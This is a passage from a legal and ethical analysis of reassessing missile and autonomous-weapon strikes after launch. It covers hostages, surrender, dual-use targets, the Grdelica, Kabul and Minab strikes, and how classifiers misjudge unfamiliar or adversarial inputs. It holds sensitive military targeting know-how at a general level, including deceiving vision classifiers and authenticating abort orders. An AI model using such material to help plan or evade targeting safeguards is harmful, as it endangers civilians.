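A broader reading would include what the attacking force as a whole knows. Suppose the report about the hostages reaches headquarters at minute 45, but a clerk leaves it unread until after the strike. The force then has the information, but the officer in charge does not know it. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that commanders decide on the basis of information reasonably available to them at the time. This wording protects an officer from blame for a report they had no means of seeing, but gives less protection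 to a headquarters that had 17 minutes and no procedure for passing on urgent reports.

According to Sari, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. Such a system can help the people controlling missiles in flight decide whether to cancel an attack only if the commander connects it to them.

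It is harder to say what counts as apparent to a machine. If the attacker relies on software to detect people and break off the attack, it makes sense for a detection to trigger the duty. Otherwise, the attacker could replace a human observer with a machine and disclaim whatever it detected. But if the software only compares outlines, calling the hostages' presence apparent would stretch the word too far. The stronger objection is to the earlier decision to send a weapon that could not detect people to a place where people might arrive.

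That complaint may be hard to enforce. The International cyber law: interactive toolkit finds hints in legal writing and state practice that careless precautions break the law only if harm follows. If so, a commander who launches with no means of watching, and happens to hit an empty command post, may not have broken the law.

### Is there a duty to fit a data link?

Article 57 does not mention data links. The best argument for a duty to use them comes from the rule on choosing weapons. The ICRC says the law may require an attacker to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. A ship's captain who has missiles both with and without data links would then need a good reason to fire one without a link at a building in a city an hour's flight away.

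The claim that states must buy linked missiles goes further, since a captain can choose only from what is on the ship. The ICRC says that designers of autonomous weapons need to let users monitor and deactivate them, so that users can cancel attacks. But it also wants a new treaty to require this, which suggests that the present duty is less clear than it would like. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states must develop, in line with their resources, the ability to gather information. Her argument supports better surveillance more than it supports putting a receiver in every missile.

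Schmitt and Thurnher warn that enemies can jam the links to unmanned weapons or attack them through computer networks. This is a good reason not to depend entirely on a link, but a weaker reason to leave one out, because a missile can follow a preset rule if its link fails.

Hacking is a more serious objection because a link could let the enemy take control of the weapon. In one of the toolkit's examples, a defending state hacks an incoming missile and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood in the attacker's country. The toolkit suggests that the attacker's precautions could include securing the missile's controls against hacking, though it finds no explicit state practice confirming such a duty.

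On the present evidence, there is no general duty to fit missiles with a data link, but there is a good case for choosing a linked missile when one is available and the target's surroundings may change. If a missile has a working link and nobody at headquarters is ready to use it, the attacker is probably not doing everything feasible.

### Is redirecting a missile a new attack?

Diverting a missile may fulfil one legal duty and breach another. In the first incident of the interactive toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a state launches a missile at what it believes is a military building and learns during the flight that the building is an occupied civilian home. The state diverts the missile into an empty car park nearby, a tactic soldiers call "shift cold".

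The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Matthew King treat such a diversion as a continuation of the original attack, because the same people are still guiding the same weapon. The toolkit objects that someone has made a new decision to direct force at a new place. If the operator had sent the missile towards a larger crowd, it would be very odd to say the original attack had merely continued.

Another scholar, Adil Haque, treats the diversion as cancelling or suspending the attack if its sole purpose is to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The toolkit objects that this makes the definition of an attack depend on motive. It instead treats the diversion as both cancelling the first attack and beginning a second one. Since the car park is a civilian object, the state appears to break the law by deliberately hitting it, even though Article 57 required the state to stop the strike on the home. The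 toolkit suggests that a legal defence or a different understanding of civilian objects might resolve this conflict.

The toolkit is right that an operator must answer for where a diverted missile lands. But Haque's approach gives the more sensible result, because it doesn't make the operator choose between two violations. People near the new impact point would still have some protection, since the duty of constant care applies to all military operations and would require the operator to look for the safest place to bring the missile down. This protection is weaker than a ban on attacking civilian objects.

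In the command-post case, redirecting the missile to another enemy headquarters on its stored list would be a new attack under all of these views, except perhaps Schmitt and King's. Sending it into a farmer's field would raise the same problem as sending it into the car park, because the field and its crops are civilian objects. Sending it into empty sea would avoid that problem.

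## Civilians, hostages and surrendering soldiers who appear after launch

People are harder to keep track of than buildings because their legal protection can change within seconds, as the ICRC points out. An attacker may fire at an enemy soldier who is fighting, but not at one who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or their wounds have left them defenceless. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it when they stop. Other people's status stays the same, but they walk into the area that the warhead will hit.

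### Presence, status and intention

Software can respond to a person only if a sensor detects them. A heat camera can often detect people in the open, but smoke, trees and roofs obstruct its view.

The person's status is harder to establish. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) suggests that software might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work on a battlefield with no civilians. In the command-post case, if a guard carrying a rifle walked a hostage to the door, the hostage would be within half a metre of a firearm, and the program would identify both as soldiers.

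Whether a person is a lawful target sometimes depends on intention, which no sensor measures. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if they plan to sell them, but is a lawful target during the theft if they are helping the enemy. The ICRC also notes that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, like someone waiting in ambush, or wave incoherently in pain.

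Hostages can be hard to recognise in all of these ways. They may be indoors, dressed like their captors and too frightened to signal. Captors who want to deter a strike have a reason to announce that they hold hostages, so the attacker may hear about them from a broadcast even if they don't appear on camera. But captors hiding hostages from a rescue team will try to keep any news of them from getting out.

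### Hostages and human shields in law

A hostage is someone whom captors hold and threaten in order to force others to act or refrain from acting. A human shield is someone whose presence a fighting force uses to protect a military objective. International humanitarian law forbids taking hostages and using human shields. Hostages who are used as shields against their will keep their civilian protection, so an attacker must count them when assessing proportionality.

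Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans the use of civilians as shields. Under the same article, a violation by one side does not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. An attacker must therefore still cancel a disproportionate strike when captors use hostages as shields. Lawyers still disagree about whether the captors' crime affects how much civilian harm counts as disproportionate.

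On one view, each hostage counts as much as any other civilian. The British military manual is less strict. It says the attacker must still take precautions, but the enemy's unlawful conduct may be taken into account when judging whether civilian harm is proportionate. The first edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015, went further and said that harm to human shields would not make an attack disproportionate, although attackers still had to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon dropped that position in a revision the following year.

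The main argument for giving hostages less weight is that it reduces the incentive to take them. If 40 hostages can protect a command post, armies that obey the law will be at a disadvantage against those that break it. A second, moral argument is that captors bear much of the blame for deaths they deliberately made likely.

The moral argument seems weak, because blaming the captors more does not weaken the hostages' claim to their lives. The incentive argument is better, but it works only if captors know and care about the discount, and some would be glad to show the world that the attacker had killed hostages. The discount also depends on why the captors moved the hostages. If the captors only needed somewhere to lock them up, the hostages were not shields, and an officer who reads a two-line report at minute 45 probably can't tell which reason applies.

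### Two hostages or forty

Suppose that, before launch, the commander judged that destroying the command post would justify at most ten expected civilian deaths, and that the missile would kill everyone in the building. (Whether anyone can sensibly fix such a number is a separate problem.)

If hostages count in full, two are within the limit and 40 are far above it. If each counts as half, the totals become one and 20, and the results are the same. The strike involving 40 hostages would be within the limit only if each counted as a quarter or less. If hostages count for nothing, proportionality permits both strikes.

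With this limit, counting each hostage as half a civilian changes the answer only when there are between 11 and 20 hostages, so the dispute matters less than one might expect. The exception is the view that hostages count for nothing, which would permit the strike however many there were. That view is very hard to reconcile with Article 51.

Even if the strike passes the proportionality test, the attacker must also take feasible precautions to spare the two hostages. If the missile can circle for ten minutes while the attacker's staff find out whether the guards are about to move the hostages, the crew should probably wait. If the enemy staff will still be in the command post tomorrow, a later strike might kill no hostages. Delay is much harder to justify when the post is directing an assault that is killing the attacker's own troops.

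The officer also doesn't need to be certain about the report. If there is a one-in-four chance that 40 hostages are inside, the expected toll is already ten. But that figure depends on the number of hostages, and a camera that records a few people entering the building in the last 42 seconds can't show how many are already there.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing when the bomb arrived, and at least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, later reviewed the attack and accepted that the bridge was a legitimate military objective.

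NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the pilot was many miles away, watching the aim point on a screen of about five inches, and saw movement with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the video, argued that the crew had considerably more time. The committee concluded that even on his estimate, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react.

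If Clark was right, no software could have saved the train in the time left. On Wenz's figures, software might have saved it. Suppose the train came into view seven seconds before impact and the bomb could turn at twice the acceleration of gravity, as assumed earlier for the missile. A person who needed five seconds to react would have had two left, enough to move the point of impact by about 39 metres. Software that reacted in one second could have moved it by about 350 metres. But someone would have had to program the software to look for trains. Software that only tracked the bridge would have kept steering towards it.

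The second bomb is more troubling. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing, flew round and aimed at its other end. According to Clark, smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached, and the first impact had pushed the train forward, so the second bomb hit the train too. The committee's members disagreed about whether this attack involved recklessness but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) criticised NATO for not suspending the attack once it was evident that the first bomb had struck civilians.

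Amnesty's criticism is persuasive, because by then the crew knew about the train and had time to fly round again. Clark said the pilot believed he still had to accomplish the mission. A simple program that required a clear image of the aim point might have done better by rejecting the smoky picture. But it would not have taken the passengers into account, so in clear weather it might have approved the second strike.

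Two days later, human doubt did stop an attack, but too late for many of the victims. NATO pilots bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo from about 11.10 a.m., believing that they were military convoys, and killed around 70 to 75 civilians. At about 12.40, someone pointed out that Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size, and NATO suspended the attacks around 1 p.m. A target profile for a single vehicle would not have included that knowledge about convoys. Yet the camera also had an advantage over the pilots. NATO said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye.

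### The hostages nobody saw in 2015

In January 2015, a US drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. Al-Qaeda had held Weinstein since 2011 and Lo Porto since 2012.

President Barack Obama announced the hostages' deaths in April 2015. He said the intelligence behind the strike included hundreds of hours of surveillance, and that officials had believed there were no civilians in the compound. He gave no times for the strike, so his account does not show what anyone saw in the last minutes. But the mistake he described began well before launch, when the people watching the compound did not know the hostages were already inside.

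Hundreds of hours of video surveillance can be weak evidence that a compound holds no hostages. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 compounds hold hostages, and that long surveillance reveals them in only 6 of those 20 because captors keep them indoors. The other 14 look the same as the 980 compounds without hostages. The chance that an apparently clear compound holds hostages has fallen only from 2% to 1.4%, and another hundred hours of the same kind of video might hardly change it.

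An algorithm could have helped if there were clues that tired analysts missed, such as more food going in than the known residents would eat. It could also have counted everyone who entered and left over several weeks, but the count would have been wrong if the hostages arrived before the surveillance began and never went outside. Faster reactions would not have helped, because there was nothing in view to react to. The better safeguard would have been to treat the building's occupancy as uncertain because nobody could see inside, especially when its occupants belonged to a group known to hold hostages.

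### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected militants to use in another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command (2021), said at a press briefing that as many as six drones were watching a suspected militant compound that morning. A white Corolla arrived there at 8.52 a.m., and American forces followed it for about eight hours.

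The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the car's occupants collected a computer bag at one stop, which alarmed the team because the airport bomber had used one. The team also thought the containers that Ahmadi's colleagues loaded into the car were explosives. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties, says he often collected water for aid distribution.

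The car pulled into a courtyard at 4.51 p.m., and a missile hit it at 4.53. The strike team had reported only two men there. The explosion killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributed the civilian casualties to execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns, but found no violation of law. The inspector general who led the investigation said that careful study of the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before launch, though CBS News reported that nobody noticed the child at the time.

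Another warning came too late. In *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand cite three unnamed sources who said the CIA sent its warning just after launch. If so, the team would have had only seconds to receive the message, believe it and steer the missile away. The inspector general found that even the support crews operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, which is slow for urgent messages.

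Software that detected people in the video might have marked the child two minutes before launch, because its detections would not have depended on suspicions about the Corolla. But according to a declassified investigation quoted by Airwars, trees and a courtyard overhang limited the view, so the software might also have missed the child. A program that scored suspicious behaviour could easily have done worse than the analysts. It would probably have counted the suspected compound, the bag and the heavy containers as suspicious, much as the analysts did, and its high score would have made the team more confident.

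The inspector general warned against drawing general lessons from a strike carried out under such pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions whether the problem was so unusual, and Airwars offers evidence that it was not. In Ramadi in 2015, a targeting team mistook a child for "an unknown heavy object", and reviewers recognised a small person only when they watched the video on a 62-inch television. In Raqqa in 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons. The strike that followed killed at least seven civilians.

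Human observers failed for different reasons at Grdelica, in the 2015 strike and in Kabul, so no single remedy would have worked for all three. The Grdelica crew needed more time before the first bomb hit and more willingness to stop before the second. The team in 2015 needed information its cameras did not provide. The Kabul team had at least one useful image and needed somebody to look for children in it, ideally somebody who had not spent eight hours following the car. Software seems most promising for that last task, provided it can delay a launch but not approve one.

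These cases don't show how often human reassessment works, because strikes that an operator calls off rarely lead to an investigation.

### Can a weapon recognise surrender?

Sparrow asks the narrower question of whether autonomous weapons could recognise that the enemy has surrendered. He assumes that they will be able to tell military objects from civilian ones in at least some settings. Accepting surrender saves the lives of those who surrender and of the soldiers who would otherwise have to keep fighting them. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*, including those who clearly express an intention to surrender.

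According to Sparrow, software would have to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. A tank looks much the same from one minute to the next, but a surrendering soldier may drop a weapon, leave cover and raise both hands, possibly in smoke or poor light. The software would have to interpret these actions in context. The ICRC says there is no single agreed sign of surrender. France and Belgium, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

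In 2015, Sparrow expected these difficulties to last perhaps several decades. Computer vision has since improved a lot, and programs can now track people's limbs in ordinary video, so his point about perception is weaker than it was. His point about context has held up better, because a program may track a raised arm perfectly and still not establish whether the person is surrendering or about to throw a grenade.

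Sparrow considers several remedies, including human permission for each attack and electronic beacons that soldiers could switch on to surrender, but doubts that any would entirely solve the problem. Getting permission requires a working communications link to the weapon. Beacons would help only soldiers who had them, and an enemy could switch one on to escape an attack and then resume fighting.

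He distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which have little opportunity to operate independently between release and impact, from those on a "long leash". He thinks using a weapon that can't recognise surrender can still be ethical if the target has only a brief chance to surrender after launch. Weapons that operate independently for long periods will remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

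The ICRC goes further and wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that using large numbers of such weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to denial of quarter, the war crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. For example, a swarm that searches a trench line for human shapes could keep attacking until nobody was left alive.

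Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the law permits artillery shells, which don't recognise surrender either. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers in their ability to comply with the law, which is fairer than expecting perfection. A frightened soldier may shoot someone who is reaching for a white cloth. An army can accept losing a drone, so it could program the drone to hold fire whenever a gesture was unclear. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also addresses the objection about surrender, and describes modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

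The comparison with artillery works for short flights, and Sparrow largely agrees with it there. It is much less convincing for a weapon that circles over soldiers for hours, because they have time to surrender and the attacker has chosen a weapon that cannot respond. Holding fire when gestures are unclear is a better answer, but the weapon must have sensors that can detect the gestures, and the army must accept that enemy soldiers will learn to make them. The drone also can't take prisoners, so someone has to reach the soldiers before they escape or rejoin the fight.

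An enemy radar crew could stop a Harpy's attack by switching off the radar, whether to surrender or only to hide, but not by raising their hands while the radar was still transmitting.

In the command-post case, the staff probably don't know that a missile is coming, so they have no reason to signal to it. They might still surrender to ground troops at minute 30, when the missile is 468 km away. Those troops could easily recognise the surrender, but the staff's survival would then depend on whether the missile's crew learned of the surrender and could still divert the missile.

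## Buildings and infrastructure whose use changes, and intelligence that comes late

Some objects, such as an office block that houses an enemy command post, are military objectives only for a time. A tank is easier to classify because armies build tanks for fighting.

Additional Protocol I lists four ways in which an object can contribute to military action. A tank, warship or military radar does so by its nature. A hill can do so by its location, for example if it overlooks a road the army needs. "Purpose" means intended future use, as with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and "use" means how the object is used now, as with a hotel that houses troops. In every case, destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time.

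Bridges and power stations are often called "dual-use" because they serve soldiers and civilians at once. The law has no such category and classifies every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. A power station that supplies a radar base may be a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh the harm to everyone else who depends on it.

An object's shape and heat don't reliably reveal its use or purpose. A power station's turbines give off much the same heat whoever gets the electricity, and purpose depends on what the enemy plans to do with the object.

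The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the status of these objects is more stable and they are usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC adds that armies already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships.

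The restriction is sensible but leaves some problems unsolved. Wrecked tanks and tanks in museums still look like tanks, though destroying them would probably achieve nothing. The restriction would also limit some forces more than others. An army fighting rebels who use pick-up trucks would be limited more than the rebels, because they have few objects that are military by nature and the army has many. But the army could still attack the trucks with weapons whose operators choose each target, so this disadvantage seems acceptable.

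### Harm that occurs away from the target

Attackers must consider indirect harm to civilians if it is reasonably foreseeable. The ICRC says this applies no matter how far from the target or how long after the strike the harm occurs.

Suppose a power station supplies an air-defence headquarters and a hospital 12 km away. The hospital has 20 patients on ventilators, a second power line and a generator. If the second line has a 20% chance of failing and the generator a 25% chance, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 5%. The expected death toll from destroying the power station is therefore one patient.

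While the missile is in flight, another strike cuts the second line. The hospital would now depend on its generator alone, so the expected toll rises to five. The missile's camera shows the same power station as before. Headquarters could notice the change only if someone had a map of the grid, knew what the other strike had hit and connected the two.

The military advantage of a strike can also change out of the weapon's view. Destroying a bridge may help an attacker a great deal just before an enemy column crosses it, but very little an hour later, when the next people on it may be refugees. Similarly, suppose that cutting power to the headquarters requires strikes on two power stations, and the first missile malfunctions. The second missile would still black out thousands of homes, but for little or no military advantage, and its sensor would not detect that this had changed.

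### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Until 2015, the Minab school's grounds belonged to a neighbouring naval base, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). The base belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings were visible from above. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as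 a school.

American targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), one intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, the Reuters report *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cited an Iranian ambassador's figure of 150 students, and The Week gave a total of at least 175. In July, The New Arab cited Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, but *Do not forget Minab*, in the state-aligned Tehran Times, gives 168 as the total death toll. It adds that Minab's prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 students. *U.N. Fact-Finders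 Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), from a commentator's newsletter, reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children. These last two counts are probably the most reliable, because they nearly agree and include breakdowns.

Most of what is public about the cause comes from anonymous sources. In March, two of them told Ali and Stewart that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. By then, a preliminary military inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible. The New York Times, which The Week quotes, traced the outdated data to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

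In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab's summary of their account, the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but its findings never reached the database. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites another CNN report, that the military had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike.

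A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. In the mission's view, the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission is not a court and cannot bring charges. The Pentagon replied that its own investigation was continuing.

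The mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", as quoted in Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. This means the missiles hit the building the crews aimed at, but it does not show that anyone involved knew it was a school. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

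Days later, the Los Angeles Times published an account from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. They described a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. Staff used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. It cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

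Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units. The team at U.S. Central Command, which ran the operation, shrank from ten people to one. The officials said nobody from any such team had reviewed the site. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error.

CNN's sources and these officials describe somewhat different failures. If staff dismissed warnings that the software displayed, they had a reason to doubt the target, whereas if they were waiting for a warning that never came, they trusted the software too much. Both may be true, perhaps because warnings were so common that staff stopped reading them. The difference matters for the charge of recklessness, which depends on whether people were aware of the risk. The Pentagon's report, which officials said had been nearly complete for several months, might settle what happened.

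### What a check in flight could have caught

The strike on Minab was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because Maven is a decision-support system and people approved the target to which the Tomahawk missiles flew. The building had been a school for about ten years, so an officer who watched only for changes after launch would have had none to report.

A sensor that compared the building with a stored outline would probably not have stopped the strike. If the stored picture dated from 2013, the new wall might have caused a mismatch, but such software has to tolerate small differences. A recent picture would have matched, and anyone who looked at it carefully could have seen the painted walls before launch.

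A person watching live video had a better chance of recognizing the school, because the video might have shown the play markings or children outside as the missile approached. But if 1,000 missiles with one-hour flights were launched at an even rate over a day, about 42 would be in the air at once, and many more during an opening salvo. Each would need someone with time to look for signs of a school at a site listed as a naval facility.

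According to a photo caption in The Week, two strikes hit the school 40 minutes apart. If this is right, images of the damage or the first videos from the town might have reached Central Command in time to stop the second strike. The missile would have needed a working link, and someone would have had to connect the videos with that target.

Parents were hurrying to collect their children when the missiles arrived, so even a short delay might have saved many lives. But someone who believed the building was a naval facility had no reason to think about school hours.

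A simple program that compared target coordinates with public online maps before launch would probably have found the school. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and that the function has already caught some anomalies.

### How quickly intelligence goes out of date

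A simple model can help compare the danger of old data with the danger of a long flight. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from real strikes. Suppose the intelligence about a target is correct when collected, and the target's status has a 2% chance of changing in each later hour. The probability that the intelligence is still correct after *t* hours is 0.98^*t*, so the probability that it is wrong is 1 − 0.98^*t*.

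| Last check of the target | At launch | After a one-hour flight | After six hours of loitering |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| 24 hours before launch | 38% | 40% | 45% |

With day-old intelligence, most of the risk exists before launch. If staff check the target just before launch, the risk at impact falls from 40% to 2%. Without that check, even a perfect system for reporting changes during the flight reduces it only to 38%. For a drone that loiters for six hours after a fresh check, the entire 11% risk arises after launch, so reassessment in flight is much more valuable.

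Buildings usually change more slowly than this, so in a case like Minab the length of the flight hardly matters. If the chance of a change were 2% a year, ten-year-old information would be wrong about 18% of the time, and an hour's flight would add less than one chance in 400,000 of a change.

The model's largest omission is the enemy's reaction. Once the first bombs fall, commanders leave their headquarters, soldiers move into hotels and captors may move hostages. If the rate of change rises to 10% an hour, the chance of error after six hours of loitering is 47% instead of 11%.

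The model also assumes that the original information was correct and that a changed target never changes back. Troops may leave a hotel in the morning and return at night. Errors can also affect many targets at once, for instance if the targets all come from the same neglected database, or if a ceasefire begins while several missiles are in the air. The model gives every mistake the same weight, although a missile that hits an empty warehouse does far less harm than one that hits a school.

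### How new intelligence reaches a missile

Before a strike, information usually passes from intelligence analysts through imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders to the launch crew. Information that arrives after launch has to pass through much of the same chain in minutes, when many of these people are already working on other targets.

In the command-post case, suppose an observer reports the hostages at minute 43, three minutes after they arrive. By minute 48, an analyst has matched the address to an entry in the target database. At minute 50, a duty officer learns that a missile is heading there. At minute 55, the commander decides to stop the attack, and the order reaches the missile a minute later, when it is 94 km from the building.

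This leaves more than six minutes to divert the missile, but all five steps have to work. If each independently succeeded 90% of the time, the order would get through only 59% of the time. Faster radios would not help much, because transmission takes only one of the 16 minutes.

At Minab, the information stopped at the second step. The analyst's 2019 remark remained outside the main database for about seven years, so even a perfect data link could not have transmitted it.

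An analyst who corrects a site's record may not know that a missile is already heading for the site, especially if the operation is secret. Headquarters could keep a live list of targets under attack and automatically alert the responsible officer when someone changes a listed target's record. This would not require advanced AI. But the system would have to send alerts only for changes that might stop a strike, or officers dealing with hundreds of targets would soon ignore them.

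### Messages that may be false

An enemy has good reasons to send false messages to a missile or to the people controlling it. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons are vulnerable to hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals).

The missile can check who sent an order. One common method uses a secret key shared by the missile and its controllers. The sender's computer combines the key with the message to produce a short code, and the missile repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the codes differ. Each message also carries a running number, so the missile can reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. The missile should reject even abort orders that fail these tests, because otherwise the enemy could stop every attack by radio.

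A valid code doesn't prove that the order is based on true information. An honest officer may pass on a false report of hostages, so people at headquarters have to judge the report itself. They should demand less evidence to delay a strike than to redirect one, because a false order to circle only wastes fuel and time, while a false order to hit another building could kill everyone inside. It would be reasonable to let one authorised officer order a delay, but to require a second officer and a fresh check of the new target before a redirection.

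Suppose 5% of command posts hold hostages, and the enemy always announces it when they do. The enemy also falsely announces hostages at 20% of the other posts. An announcement then raises the probability that hostages are present from 5% to about 21%. The announcement is still probably false, but a one-in-five chance of killing 40 hostages is enough reason to delay and check.

If announcements regularly stop missiles, the enemy will learn to make them at every command post. The probability after an announcement then falls back to 5%, and headquarters needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a sighting by its own observer.

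## Why algorithms struggle with unknown unknowns

Headquarters can prepare for false announcements of hostages because someone has thought of them and can estimate how often they occur. Software is much worse at handling events that nobody has thought of.

A known risk is a possible event whose probability people can reasonably estimate. If 2 of every 100 missiles of a certain type have gone off course in tests, the crew in the command-post case can plan for a 2% chance that theirs will too. A known unknown is a question that people know they can't yet answer. The crew knows that buildings have occupants and that nobody has looked inside this one since morning, so it can ask for another look.

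An unknown unknown is a possibility that a system's designers and users never considered, so they never assigned it a probability. Suppose doctors from a charity persuade the enemy commander to lend them the ground floor of the command post, and at minute 30 they start vaccinating children there. Nobody on the attacker's side has imagined this. Once somebody writes such a possibility down, it is no longer an unknown unknown, so no list of them can be complete.

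The same event can be a known unknown to one person and an unknown unknown to another. A crew whose enemy has moved prisoners before will wonder whether there are hostages at the target, but the engineers who wrote the missile's outline-matching software ten years earlier may never have thought of that possibility.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several categories. Modern classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands of images as "launcher", "lorry" or "tank", and a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, computes a score for each label. The scores are almost random at first, but training software gradually adjusts the numbers so that the correct label scores higher. After many rounds, the network usually labels new images of the same sort correctly.

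The network identifies a launcher by whatever patterns separated the labels in its training images, not by a definition. Those patterns might be the long tubes on the vehicle or the sandy ground of the test range in the photos.

In a common design, the last step turns the scores into percentages. The program raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for tank become 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which gives "launcher" about 94%.

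These percentages always add up to 100. If the camera sees a combine harvester, the program still has to divide the 100% among launcher, lorry and tank, because it has no other labels. The percentages also depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −4, −7 and −8 would again give "launcher" 94%. Those low scores could mean that the harvester matches every label badly, but "launcher" slightly less badly than the others. An officer who sees only the 94% can't tell this from a good match.

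Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, measured how often a detector, a program that locates and labels objects, gives familiar labels to unfamiliar objects in everyday photographs. They trained it on 20 kinds of object and tested it on 15,704 objects of other kinds. The detector located 67.3% of these and gave every one it located a label from the 20 it had learned. It labelled trucks as cars 66% of the time. "Car" is a reasonable label for a truck when there is no better one, and the error does no harm in a photo album. But for a program trained only on military vehicles, "launcher" might be an equally reasonable label for a harvester.

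### When conditions differ from the training images

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, snow may cover the ground, or farmers may start carrying irrigation pipes on their lorries. The network's confidence can stay high because the pipes may produce the same pattern as launch tubes.

People sometimes find these errors baffling. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper on the law of war, cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. Classifiers identified an elephant, while people still saw the shape of a cat. Texture had apparently been enough to tell the animals apart in the training images, where elephants had grey skin and cats did not.

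In war, the enemy causes some of the shift deliberately. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, but an enemy can also design inputs that exploit patterns a learned classifier relies on and a person would ignore. These inputs could hide a launcher or, more dangerously for civilians, make something harmless resemble one. Training a classifier on deceptive examples helps against similar tricks, but Kwik says that complete security is impossible. He also points out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, which the defender cannot counter before learning of it. A user who did not know about the weakness was therefore not necessarily negligent.

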